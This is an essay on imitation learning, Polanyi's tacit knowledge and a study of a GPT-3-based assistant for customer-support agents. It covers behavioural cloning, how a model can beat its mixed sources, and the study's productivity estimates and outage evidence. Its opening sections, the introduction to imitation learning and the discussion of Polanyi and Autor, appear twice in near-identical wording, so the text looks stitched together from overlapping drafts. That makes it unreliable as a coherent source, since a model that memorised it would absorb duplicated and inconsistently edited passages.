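# What AI Assistants Trained on Top Workers' Records Show About Learning from Demonstrations

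## Tacit skill, demonstrations and what a model can take from them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of people doing it, rather than from rules a programmer wrote or from its own trial and error. Each record, called a demonstration, pairs a situation with what someone did in it, such as a customer's complaint and the reply, or a chess position and the move. The people who gave the demonstrations are the model's sources.

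Some companies now give their staff an AI assistant that learned from colleagues' past work and suggests what to do next. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied one such assistant used by customer-support agents and found that it helped beginners and weaker agents far more than the best ones. A natural explanation is that the software learned what the best agents do and passed it on to everyone else. It still isn't obvious why a program that copies a mixed group would resemble its best members, since they wrote only some of the chats. The program could instead perform at the group's average level or, more surprisingly, better than anyone in it.

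### Knowing more than one can tell

The best workers often can't explain how they do their work, so an employer can't always learn their methods by asking. Skill that people can use but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, built a theory of knowledge on this observation, which he put in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell".

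Polanyi's article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) opens with a cyclist, who can ride well even if he doesn't know how he keeps his balance or is quite wrong about it. Another example is a medical student, who can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still be unable to diagnose it until he has practised at the bedside. We can also recognise a familiar face at a glance, but when a witness assembled a suspect's likeness from the British police's file of 550 facial features, the result was only one clue among others.

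Polanyi answers two objections to the idea that skill is tacit. The first is that engineers can film a skilled movement and break it into parts, so perhaps the skill could have been put into words after all. He grants that this is useful in training, but replies that nobody acquires a skill just by learning its parts, because the learner also has to find the knack of coordinating them. The second objection is that people do teach skills, so they must be able to convey them. He replies that instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil closes by intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher was not able to tell him.

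In 2014 the economist David Autor used the name Polanyi's paradox for the problem that people easily perform many tasks whose rules nobody can state. A conventional computer program can't do these tasks, because a programmer would have to write the rules down. This largely explains which work computers took over first. Data entry and bookkeeping follow steps that someone can spell out, but writing a tactful email to refuse an employee a raise doesn't, because no one can define in advance what makes a tone conciliatory.

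Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a model trained on many polite refusals can write another without anyone defining politeness. They conclude that such models can acquire tacit knowledge from their training examples.

That seems right to me as far as the record goes, but a record can leave out what mattered.

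## Tacit skill, demonstrations and what a model can take from them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of people doing it, rather than from a programmer's rules or its own trial and error. Each record, called a demonstration, pairs a situation with what someone did in it, such as a customer's complaint with the reply, or a chess position with the move. The people who gave the demonstrations are the model's sources.

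Some companies now give their staff an AI assistant that learned from colleagues' past work and suggests what to do next. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied one used by customer-support agents and found that it helped beginners and weaker agents far more than the best ones. A natural explanation is that the software learned what the best agents do and passed it on to everyone else. But the best agents wrote only some of the chats, and it isn't obvious why a program that copies a mixed group should end up resembling its best members. It could instead perform at the group's average or, more surprisingly, better than anyone in it.

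### Knowing more than one can tell

The best workers often can't explain how they do their work, so an employer can't always learn their methods by asking. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, built a theory of knowledge on this observation. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is skill that people can exercise but cannot fully put into words.

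Polanyi's article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) opens with a cyclist who rides perfectly well, though he may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or quite a wrong one. Similarly, a medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still be unable to diagnose it until he has practised at the bedside. People also recognise a familiar face at a glance, but when witnesses assembled a suspect's likeness from the 550 facial features that the British police then kept on file, the result was only one clue among others.

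Polanyi takes up two objections. The first is that engineers can study a skilled movement and break it into parts, so perhaps the skill could have been put into words all along. He grants that this helps in training, but replies that nobody acquires a skill just by learning its parts; the learner also has to find the knack of coordinating them. The second is that people do teach skills, so they must be able to convey them. He replies that instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil closes by intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher could not tell him.

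A conventional computer program can't make that effort. In 2014 the economist David Autor named the problem Polanyi's paradox. People easily perform many tasks whose rules nobody can state, so a programmer can't write those rules down. This largely explains which work computers took over first. Data entry and bookkeeping follow steps that someone can spell out, but writing a tactful email to refuse an employee a raise doesn't, because no one can fully define in advance what makes a tone conciliatory.

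Learning from examples avoids the need to spell out a skill as rules. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a model that has seen many polite refusals can write another without anyone having defined politeness. They take this as a sign that such models can acquire the tacit knowledge in their training examples.

The argument applies only where the record includes what the expert was responding to. Polanyi describes medical percussion, in which a doctor taps the patient's body and judges by touch and sound together. A written case note would record the doctor's judgment but not the sensations behind it, so a model trained on such notes could not learn how the two are connected. Support chats are an unusually good case because the text contains everything the customer tells the agent.

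Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that top agents often ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis. A novice can learn from this to ask more questions, but not which questions to ask a particular customer. The finding is therefore closer to one of the engineers' movement studies than to tacit knowledge put into words.

### Fitting the probability of each action

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) credits to work by Pomerleau in 1989. It treats imitation as ordinary prediction. For any situation *s*, the model gives each possible action *a* a probability, written π(*a*|*s*). Training then adjusts the model to make this penalty as small as possible, on average over all the demonstrations:

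−log π(*a*|*s*)

Here *a* is what the person did. The penalty is zero if the model gave that action a probability of 1, about 0.7 if it gave one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred, so the penalty is large when the model gives a very low probability to something the person did. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that minimising this penalty amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation. In other words, training picks the model under which the recorded behaviour was most probable.

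When the same situations keep coming back, the solution is just counting. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022), the best-fitting probability of an action is the share of the time that the sources took it in that situation. If agents answered a login complaint by asking about the caps lock key in 60 chats out of 100, the model gives that reply 60%. For a situation that no source ever met, the counting version gives every action the same probability, which is to say that it guesses. (Large neural networks can do better than this, because they carry over what they learned from similar situations.)

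A bad guess can lead to another unfamiliar situation and another guess, so errors can compound. The same paper gives an upper limit on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the number of steps in the task, until it reaches a ceiling. However, for experts who always act the same way in the same situation, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* derives guarantees that do not depend on the length of the task. An office assistant is less exposed to the problem because a worker reads each suggestion and can reject it.

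For assistants that learn from a whole workforce, a bigger worry is that −log π(*a*|*s*) doesn't depend on whether the action was any good. Reinforcement learning does take this into account, because the program learns from rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a basic reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE. The program tries an action, observes the reward that follows, and shifts its parameters to make the action more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. If the total reward is negative, the shift goes the other way. Behavioural cloning makes the same kind of shift but gives every action in the records a weight of one, so a rude reply that lost the customer counts as much as a reply that solved the problem.

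To change that, someone has to add a quality label, which records a demonstration's result or the skill of the person who gave it. Developers can then drop the poor demonstrations or give them less weight in training. They can also include the label in the situation the model is shown, so that the model learns what people do in chats that end well and the user can ask for that behavior.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that models which see tasks done both well and badly can implicitly learn what sets the high performers apart. This is plausible for a model that learns to predict good outcomes, which is how they go on to describe it. It doesn't follow for a model that only imitates, because without labels such a model learns that good and bad replies both occur, and how often. The assistant they studied did have labels for the outcomes of chats and for "top" agents.

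### What can come out of a mixed group

Workplace records nearly always contain both good and poor demonstrations. A model that simply copies them will reproduce both, in the same proportions as in the records.

Denoising removes errors that vary within one source or between sources, leaving the common correct action. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a group taking a vote. A model can get the same effect from low-temperature sampling, which makes it choose its most probable outputs more often than it would by following the probabilities it learned.

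Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, uses "average" in a different sense from the one above. The paper argues that a model which consistently gives the average answer will beat the average person, because the error of the average is smaller than the average of the errors. That is true of numerical guesses, and it is a case of denoising, since the model merges many answers into one. A model that averages in the sense above instead gives one person's answer one time and another's the next, with each person's mistakes intact.

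In skill selection, the model follows the sources who are good at the situation at hand. Abreu and colleagues imagine a group that sends questions about cryptography to the cryptographer and those about international law to the lawyer. The model doesn't strictly need labels for this, as long as people mostly write about what they know. For this reason, Cunningham expects a language model to answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer. The same mechanism makes the model worse than an average person on subjects where the people who write the most know the least.

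Cunningham also quotes the observation that ChatGPT gives more intelligent answers to more intelligent questions. If so, a model that imitates faithfully could put novices at a disadvantage, because a clumsy opening to a chat would make a clumsy continuation more likely.

Skill generalization goes further, in that the model combines knowledge from different sources to handle a case that none of them could handle alone. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a cryptographer and a lawyer who work out together whether an embargo on an algorithm would be legal. Neither could settle the question alone, so no demonstration contains the answer. The model has to infer it from some structure that the two bodies of knowledge share.

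### Three workers and one question

An invented example shows how averaging, denoising and labels differ. Three support agents keep getting the same question, which has one right reply and two tempting wrong ones. The expert gives the right reply 90% of the time, and each of the two novices gives it 40% of the time. All three agents split their errors evenly between the wrong replies and answer equally often, and nothing in the chat shows which agent is typing.

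A model that faithfully copies the mixture gives the right reply (90 + 40 + 40) / 3 = 56.7% of the time. This equals the average agent's score because the model behaves as if it picked one of the three agents at random for each chat. Each wrong reply appears only 21.7% of the time, so a model that always chooses the most common reply is right every time. It beats the expert, even though most of its records came from people who are usually wrong. If the firm labels the expert's chats and the model faithfully copies only those, it scores 90%, which in this case is worse than ignoring the labels and choosing the most common reply.

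If the novices share a misconception, so that both give the same wrong reply 80% of the time and the right one 20%, the right reply falls to (90 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 43.3% of the mixture. The shared mistake makes up at least 53.3%, so the most common reply is now always wrong.

| How the model chooses its reply | Right, if the novices' errors differ | Right, if the novices share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
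| Copies the whole mixture | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| Always gives the commonest reply | 100% | 0% |
| Copies the expert only | 90% | 90% |
| Always gives the expert's commonest reply | 100% | 100% |

More chats from the same three people in the same proportions won't help, because the wrong reply will still be the most common. The model needs either labels that show who is skilled or a larger share of chats from the expert. If the expert wrote a little over 43% of the chats on this question, instead of a third, the right reply would again be the most common, even if all the expert's slips were the same mistake the novices make. This would select for skill without labels, but it requires a firm where difficult questions tend to reach the people who can answer them.

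Real novices probably resemble the second case more often than the first. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote is unreliable. Labels help only to the extent that they reflect skill. Top agents spend extra time at first asking questions before they diagnose a problem, so a firm that labelled chats by speed alone might mark some of its best work as poor.

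### Three questions to keep apart

To find out whether an assistant improves people's work, an employer compares their results with and without it. Suppose a novice from the first version of the example pastes in every suggestion from the model that copies the whole mixture. The novice rises from 40% to 56.7%. An expert who did the same would fall from 90% to 56.7%, though a real expert would presumably spot and ignore bad suggestions. Averaging alone might therefore produce large gains for beginners and little or no gain for experts, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that the model found the best agents' methods.

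The novice at 56.7% may have learned something about the product, or may drop straight back to 40% when the software goes down. Only performance without the suggestions can show which is true.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for a model that is trained only to imitate but scores higher on average than its best single source. Cunningham's bars for surpassing the people a model copied range from the lowest, beating the average person, to the highest, beating whoever is best at each question. The expert is always the best of the three agents, so the highest bar there is the expert's 90%. In a group of specialists, the highest bar is much harder to clear than the best individual's overall score.

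Testing this requires scoring the model alone on the same tasks as the workers whose records it was trained on. In the support study, customers saw only what an agent chose to send, so the productivity figures measure the agent and the assistant together.

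## A customer-support assistant trained on labelled chats

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied agents who answer technical questions for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. The researchers don't name the company, though a prompt in their appendix mentions Intuit customer support. Customers write in about payroll, taxes, bank transfers and accounts they can't get into. A chat takes about 40 minutes on average, and agents spend most of that time working out what is wrong. The company employs some agents itself and hires others through four outsourcing firms. Most of the agents work in the Philippines.

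Each chat goes to whichever agent is free, so hard questions are no more likely to reach experts than beginners. Fast agents finish more chats and so have a somewhat larger share of the records, but otherwise the model can learn whose replies to prefer only from the labels.

### From chat records to suggestions

The assistant started as GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained to predict the next word in a huge body of general text. A separate company, the assistant's developer, then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on customer-support chats labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The developer also flagged the agents whom the support company rated as "top" performers and gave their chats extra weight.

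Giving a chat a weight of two has the same effect as putting it in the records twice. In the earlier example of three agents, where two novices share a misconception, the expert writes a third of the replies and the most common reply is wrong. Doubling the weight of the expert's replies raises the expert's share to a half. The right reply then makes up (90 + 20) / 2 = 55% of the mixture, so a model that always gives the most common reply is always right. Any weight above 1.5 would be enough. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't report the weight that the developer used, or exactly how the outcome labels were used in training, so readers can't tell from the paper how far the real mixture shifted.

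The developer then trained the model further to favour replies that show empathy and point to the right documentation, and to discourage unprofessional language. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this step to a known method in which people rank several of a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The politeness of a suggestion may therefore come more from this step than from any agent's chats.

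During a chat, the assistant uses the conversation so far to suggest replies and links to the company's internal documentation. Suppose a customer can't track employees' hours on business trips. If the customer mentioned earlier that they have the premium version of the software, which includes this feature, something must be broken. If they have the standard version, they need to upgrade.

Only the agent sees the suggestions, and can paste, edit or ignore them. On average, agents used 38% of them. The assistant makes no suggestions on topics where it has too little training data, and even when the software is working normally, 30 to 40% of assisted agents' chats get none. Customers therefore saw the model's replies only on topics with enough examples to copy, which avoided many of the unfamiliar situations where an imitator's replies would be guesses.

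### How the researchers measured the effect

The data cover about 3 million chats by 5,172 agents between September 2019 and June 2021. Of these agents, 1,636 used the assistant at some point. After a small pilot in August 2020, most of the rollout took place that autumn and winter.

The rollout went slowly because each agent first had to attend a three-hour online training session, and only two of the developer's employees ran these sessions. The support company had also paid for a limited number of places. Managers chose when each agent went, and tried to send members of the same team to different sessions so that customers wouldn't face long waits. On average, 5% of a team's active agents had the assistant in October 2020, and 70% had it by January 2021. For several months, some people in an office had the assistant while others doing the same job did not.

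The main measure of productivity is resolutions per hour, the number of customer problems an agent solves in an hour. Agents with the assistant averaged 2.5, and agents who never had it averaged 1.7. But the agents who got it were averaging 2.0 beforehand, so the tool can't account for the whole gap. Comparing them only with their own earlier rates doesn't isolate the tool's effect either, because agents improve with experience and some months bring easier questions.

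The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change among agents who got the tool and subtracts the change, over the same months, among agents who didn't have it yet or never would. If the first group improved by 0.5 resolutions an hour and the second by 0.2, the method would credit the tool with 0.3. With thousands of agents starting at different times, a regression does the subtraction:

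*y*<sub>it</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> + β·AI<sub>it</sub> + γ*X*<sub>it</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

Here *y*<sub>it</sub> is the productivity of agent *i* in month *t*. δ<sub>t</sub> accounts for whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and α<sub>i</sub> accounts for the agent's usual productivity. *X*<sub>it</sub> is how long the agent has been in the job, and ε<sub>it</sub> is whatever remains unexplained. AI<sub>it</sub> is 1 if the agent has the assistant that month and 0 if not, so β is the estimated effect of having it. The estimate is right only if, without the assistant, productivity would have changed in parallel for agents who had it and agents who did not.

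The effect is 0.47 resolutions an hour when the regression controls only for the month and the office. It falls to 0.37 when the regression also controls for each agent's usual level, and to 0.30 when it controls for experience as well. The last estimate is 15% of the 1.97 resolutions an hour that agents averaged before they got the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report 15% in the 2025 journal version. They had reported 14% in the 2023 draft, and 34% for novices and low-skilled workers.

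Most of the gain was in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents completed about 15% more of them per hour, partly by handling several at once. The share of problems solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, an increase that could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. These results roughly match what the assistant was built to improve, since the developer had labelled the training chats by resolution and handling time.

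### Who gained

To compare agents of different skill, the researchers ranked them within each employer on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. They averaged the rankings over three months and divided the agents into fifths. They also grouped agents by how long they had been in the job when they got the assistant.

| Agents, when they got the assistant | Change in resolutions per hour |
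|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by skill | +0.53 |
| Second fifth | +0.32 |
| Middle fifth | +0.30 |
| Fourth fifth | +0.26 |
| Highest fifth | +0.02 |
| Less than 1 month in the job | +0.71 |
| 1–2 months | +0.39 |
| 3–6 months | +0.36 |
| 7–12 months | +0.34 |
| More than 12 months | +0.03 |

The lowest fifth gained 36%. These agents also solved a larger share of their customers' problems and got better satisfaction scores, so the quality of their work improved as well as their speed. The estimate for the highest fifth is indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error that allows a gain or loss of about 0.1. Gains were similar across the three middle fifths. If the assistant had just brought everyone up to a single level, the second-lowest fifth should have gained clearly more than the second-highest.

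The estimates by time in the job are less reliable. As the appendix describes it, the regression used for them controls for an agent's skill but not for the experience the agent later gains, which the regression for the estimates by skill does control for. New agents who never had the assistant went from about 1.8 resolutions an hour to about 2.5 in their first 8 to 10 months, so some of the 0.71 increase is probably ordinary improvement.

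The best agents handled slightly more chats per hour, but their resolution rate and satisfaction scores fell by small, statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the assistant's suggestions may distract these agents or lead them to accept an adequate reply instead of thinking of a better one. Handling more chats at once could also lower both measures. The decline could matter later because the developer keeps training the model on top agents' chats.

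### Testing the explanation

Managers decided which agents got the assistant and when. The regression compares agents with their own earlier results, so it accounts for managers preferring stronger agents. Its estimate would still be biased if managers picked agents who were about to improve anyway, but chat lengths show little sign of this. In the period before agents got the assistant, their chat times stayed within a minute of what the regression would predict, then fell by about four minutes when they got it.

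The researchers also tried to remove the effect of managers choosing which agents got the assistant first. They predicted when each agent would get it from the date anyone in the agent's team first did, which doesn't depend on which agents the manager favours. They then estimated the assistant's effect using the predicted dates instead of the actual ones. This gave a gain of 0.55 resolutions an hour instead of 0.30, mainly because the estimated effect on the share of problems solved was much larger. The estimate would still be misleading if the teams that started early were improving faster for some other reason.

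The pilot was meant to be a randomized trial, which would have given stronger evidence. About 50 agents took part, and about half of them were randomly chosen to get the assistant. However, the researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 agents they knew had got the assistant with all the agents who did not have it yet. These 22 gained 0.20 resolutions an hour, or about 10%, and their chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, the same reduction as in the main results. Random selection rules out favouritism in who got the assistant within the pilot, but the pilot group may still have differed from everyone else.

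Ordinary difference-in-differences can also give wrong estimates when agents start using the tool at different times, because it sometimes compares agents who have just got it with agents who already had it. Four newer methods avoid this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as similar, but the estimated gains range from 0.22 to 0.58 resolutions an hour, or about 11% to 29%, all clearly above zero. The evidence that the assistant raised productivity is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the gain was 15%.

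Mean reversion could distort the comparison between weak and strong agents. Some agents land in the lowest fifth because of a few unlucky months and would have recovered without help, while others land in the highest fifth after a lucky run that was bound to end. Performance would therefore rise at the bottom and fall at the top even if the assistant had no effect.

Ranking agents on three months of results reduces the problem of mean reversion. The researchers also divided agents into thirds by skill and plotted each group's resolutions per hour before and after they got the assistant. Mean reversion would have brought the groups closer together, but the rates of all three kept rising, and the researchers conclude that mean reversion does not explain the gains.

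The check is less reassuring about the best agents' decline in quality. It tracks resolutions per hour, but the declines were in resolution rate and customer satisfaction, two of the three measures used to rank those agents in the top fifth. The plot also doesn't separate out ordinary improvement, which could hide some falling back toward the average. The 36% gain at the bottom looks too large to be luck alone, but luck may partly explain the small losses at the top.

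### Newcomers who solve three problems an hour

New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months and passed 3 after five months. Those without it took 8 to 10 months to reach about 2.5. On most measures, agents with two months' experience and the assistant did at least as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The company regards anyone with over six months' experience as "very experienced".

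These curves compare different people. The agents who always had the assistant joined after the rollout began and were chosen for a limited number of places. Turnover is also high, so the later months include only those who stayed. A third group makes the comparison more convincing. These agents worked without the assistant for their first four months and improved at the same rate as those who never got it. They began to improve faster in their fifth month, when they got the assistant.

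Beginners using the model outperformed experienced staff, but this doesn't show that the model surpassed the experts it copied. The 2.5 figure is the average for experienced agents, not the level of the top performers whose chats got extra weight. Beating that average comes closest to the lowest of Cunningham's bars, and the beginners and the model achieved it together.

Resolutions per hour also depends on how fast an agent can write. Suppose someone handles three chats an hour and solves 80% of the problems, for 2.4 resolutions. With ready-made replies to paste, the same person might handle 3.9 chats at the same success rate, for 3.1 resolutions, even if the replies were no better than their own. The newest agents also solved a larger share of problems with the assistant, so time saved on typing can't be the whole explanation. But it could account for some of their lead over experienced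 agents, who had to write every reply themselves.

The curves also can't show how much the newcomers learned, because an agent who had learned the work and one who was following suggestions could produce the same curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore avoid the term "learning curve." They looked for learning separately, in periods when the software broke down.

### The comparisons that are missing

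Brynjolfsson and colleagues never compare the assistant working alone with the top agents. They could have done so in part by taking chats that were not in the training data, stopping each one at a customer message, and collecting the next reply from both the model and several top agents. Experienced judges could then have rated the replies without knowing who wrote them. But this would test only single replies, and much of the skill in this job lies in diagnosing a problem over 40 minutes. A full test would have to let the model run whole chats, including those in which it normally makes no suggestions.

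The top agents accepted the assistant's suggestions about as often as other agents did, and their resolution rate fell slightly. If the suggestions had usually been better than their own replies, the rate should have risen. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the model surpassed them, because they may have accepted suggestions mostly for routine messages, or lost quality by handling too many chats at once.

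The study also lacks a comparison with an assistant whose training ignored the "top" flag. Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret the pattern of gains as a sign that the assistant passed on the best agents' practices. They reason that the weakest agents gain the most because the suggestions are new to them, while the best agents get back what they already do. The pattern fits that account, but, as in the example of the three agents, a model that copied everyone equally could also produce it.

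Some of the help may not have come from top agents. GPT-3 could write fluent English before it was trained on any support chats. After agents got the assistant, their writing moved 0.25 points closer to a native speaker's on a five-point scale, and the improvement was larger in the Philippines than in the United States. Customers also became friendlier and asked for a manager almost 25% less often, which may be partly because the assistant was trained for tone. The links to documentation could save an agent a search even if the suggested replies were useless.

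The results by topic suggest that the assistant also helps agents by drawing on the experience of the whole workforce. It shortened chats about payroll, taxes and account access, which make up half the total, by about 10%, and chats on moderately rare topics by about 14%. The reduction was also larger on topics that a particular agent had seldom handled, even after allowing for how common the topic was overall. An agent who has never seen a certain tax problem can benefit from the chats of fifty colleagues who have, even if none of them is a top performer.

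To separate these explanations, the developer could have trained two versions of the assistant on the same chats, giving extra weight to top agents in only one, and assigned the versions to agents at random. If both had produced the same gains, the flag would have added little. The study's closest comparison is between agents who got the assistant at different times. Later starters used a model with more recent training data, and their gains in the first month were similar to those of earlier starters. This compares older and newer data, so it doesn't show what the top agents' chats contributed.

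## Did expert practice pass to the novices?

Nobody tested a version of the assistant trained without extra weight on top agents' chats, so the evidence that it spread those agents' methods is indirect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at who used the suggestions, what happened during software outages, which problems the assistant helped with and how agents' writing changed. They conclude that using the suggestions helped agents, especially weaker ones, learn the practices of stronger colleagues. In their 2023 draft, they wrote only that the assistant "may lead to worker learning", but by late 2024 they were reporting evidence that it does.

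Expert practice passed to the novices only if the suggestions contained something that top agents do and weaker agents don't, and the weaker agents adopted it. But the novices could also have gained in other ways. Pasting a reply is quicker than typing one. The assistant's fluent English may have made agents easier for customers to understand. The links to documentation saved agents from searching for it. All of these would probably help weak agents most, so the larger gains among weak agents don't show what caused them. Agents' writing could also have become more alike because they all picked up the tool's style, which may differ from that of the best agents.

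### Agents who used more suggestions

Adherence is the share of the assistant's suggestions that an agent uses. The developer counts a suggestion as used if the agent pastes it or types something very similar, and leaves out messages for which the assistant suggested nothing. Adherence averages 38%, and the middle half of agents' monthly figures runs from 23% to 50%. It varies about as much within teams as across the company.

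The researchers divided agents into fifths by their adherence in the first month. The lowest fifth gained 0.21 resolutions an hour, or about 10%. The highest fifth gained 0.43, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as close to 25%, though it is 22% of the 1.97 that agents averaged before they got the assistant. The gains rose steadily in between.

Heavy users of the suggestions gained more, as one would expect if the suggestions were useful. But agents chose how many to use, and those with the most to gain had the most reason to use them. Newer agents at first used 37% of suggestions, against 30% for agents with over a year in the job. Since newer agents gained more from the assistant anyway, this probably explains some of the difference between heavy and light users. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the seven-point gap is small next to the variation among agents.

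Brynjolfsson and colleagues address the worry about selection by looking at how adherence changed. The third of agents who started with the lowest adherence, under 20%, raised it by more than half within five months, whereas they should have kept ignoring the suggestions if they had found them no help. The heaviest users stayed just above 50%. Many agents evidently came to like the suggestions, but may have done so because they were convenient. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as everyone else, even though they gained almost nothing in productivity and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

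Higher adherence was most clearly associated with shorter chats and more chats per hour. Its relationship with resolution rates and customer satisfaction was noisier. Pasting suggestions to save typing time would produce the same pattern, so these results do little to show whether agents adopted expert practice or just pasted text. The 10% gain among agents with the lowest adherence is harder to attribute to pasting alone. The developer's adherence measure doesn't count documentation links, so those agents may have been opening the links, or reading suggestions and replying in their own words.

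The measure also counts a suggestion as used when the agent would have typed the same thing anyway. This may happen often with top agents, since the developer gave their chats extra weight in training. So even though weak and strong agents had similar adherence in this firm, the strong ones may have relied on the tool less. In a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the lowest-performing fifth of agents, by contrast, used 39% of suggestions and the highest-performing fifth used 18%.

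### When the software broke down

Agents who only paste suggestions should slow down again when the suggestions stop, while agents who have learned from them should stay faster. To test this, the researchers looked at chats during outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. Almost 100% of chats then had no suggestions, compared with the usual 30 to 40%.

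During outages of the assistant, agents' chats were 15 to 25% shorter than before they had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that agents were barely faster in outages one month after they got the assistant, but clearly faster in outages after three months. They also report that the third of agents who followed its suggestions most closely at first stayed faster during outages, while the third who followed them least did not. They suggest that agents learn by trying the assistant's advice and seeing how customers react. An agent who never tries sounding more enthusiastic, or pausing to recap the problem, may not find out that customers like it.

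The weekly estimates in the appendix show a less clear pattern. The table lists every other estimate, as the change in minutes from just before agents got the assistant. The appendix's time periods are assumed to be weeks, the unit in the matching graph.

| Weeks with the assistant | Assistant working | Outage, all agents | Outage, heaviest users | Outage, lightest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.1 | −3.5 | −5.2 | +9.4 |
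| 2 | −4.8 | +0.8 | −0.2 | no estimate |
| 4 | −4.2 | −2.4 | −4.0 | +4.9 |
| 6 | −4.3 | −7.8 | −8.6 | −2.3 |
| 8 | −3.8 | −4.7 | −2.2 | −8.1 |
| 10 | −3.6 | −4.4 | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| 12 | −3.5 | −2.0 | −4.6 | −8.9 |

For all agents together, the outage estimates are clearly below zero only in weeks 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11. By week 12 the estimate is back to 2 minutes, with a margin of error of about 6. In weeks 8 and 12, chats were 8 to 9 minutes shorter among the lightest users, who supposedly learned nothing. That is a larger fall than among the heaviest users. The estimates are so erratic that it is hard to say whether learning depended on following the suggestions.

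The size of the effect is also odd. In week 6, chats were 7.8 minutes shorter during outages but only 4.3 minutes shorter when the assistant was working. Learning could explain why agents stayed fast without the tool, but not why they would be faster. The researchers note that outages are rare and that customers may have brought different problems during them. Agents may also have handled fewer chats at once and finished each one sooner. Either explanation could account for some or all of the apparent learning.

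Agents were also speeding up before they got the assistant. In the regression for outages, their chats were about 2 minutes longer ten weeks before they got it than just before, and 3.4 minutes longer for the heaviest users. Some of the later improvement might therefore have happened without it.

An outage didn't always cut off every agent. Agents who had logged in before a crash could sometimes keep getting suggestions, as could those on a different server. The researchers identified periods when many chats were affected, so their outage data may include some chats in which the assistant was still working. A better test could compare agents who lost the suggestions with colleagues who still had them at the same hour. Chats go to whichever agent is free, so both groups would get the same mix of customers.

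Chat length is a limited measure of skill, because a chat can also be short when the agent gives up early. The company calculates resolution rates only by the month, so nobody knows whether agents solved the problems in these shorter chats.

If the improvement during outages is real, pasting and links can't fully explain the novices' gains, because agents had neither then. But the agents might have remembered facts from the documentation or a stock of well-written phrases. That would count as learning, but it doesn't require an expert's skill at diagnosing problems.

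### Common and rare problems

The assistant saved about 10% of the time spent on the most common topics, 14% on moderately rare ones, and 11% on the rarest. Less common requests include deducting child support from an employee's wages and complying with international tax treaties.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain this by comparing what the model can offer with what the agent already knows. Even a novice can probably reset a password, so a good suggestion adds little. On a moderately rare topic, the model may have hundreds of chats to learn from while any one agent has handled only a few. On the rarest topics, the model also has few examples and may suggest nothing.

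A model can help most with moderately rare problems even if it is most accurate on common ones. Suppose an agent working alone answers correctly 90% of the time on common problems, 60% on moderately rare ones and 50% on the rarest, while the model answers correctly 95%, 85% and 55% of the time. The model could then raise the agent's accuracy by 5 percentage points on common problems, 25 on moderately rare ones and 5 on the rarest.

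A second comparison supports this account. Among topics equally common across the company, the assistant cut the time spent by about 10% on those an agent had handled most often and by about 15% on those the agent had handled least. The model had roughly the same amount of training data in both cases, so the larger saving seems to come from the agent's own lack of experience.

The evidence that help falls off again for the rarest topics is weaker. The more precise estimates are 13.6% for moderately rare topics and 11.8% for the rarest, each with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The topic categories are also rough. The researchers had Gemini, Google's language model, sort the chats, and compared its sorting with that of three people on 100 of them. All three people agreed on only 30. Misfiled chats would make the categories look more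 alike than they are, so the true peak could be sharper.

Faster typing and better English should save time on any topic, so they don't easily explain why the assistant helped more with problems an agent had rarely seen. Some of the help was probably knowledge. If pasting and fluency save 10% of the time on every chat, knowledge accounts for only the remaining 4 or 5 percentage points saved on less familiar topics. That split is only a guess, because the most common topics include payroll and taxes, which aren't always easy.

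The knowledge may not have come from top agents, since ordinary colleagues' chats or the manual may have contained the answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the documentation links are especially useful for unfamiliar problems, where an agent would otherwise put the customer on hold and search. A manual contains only what someone has put into words, so finding the right page doesn't transfer tacit skill.

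### Better English

The researchers had Gemini score agents' writing on two five-point scales. One measures how easy the text is to understand, and the other measures how likely the writer is to be a native speaker of American English. For example, Filipino agents often tell customers to "have a blessed day", which is correct and clear but unusual in the United States. Two human reviewers scored 100 chats on the native-speaker scale, and their average was within 0.1 points of Gemini's.

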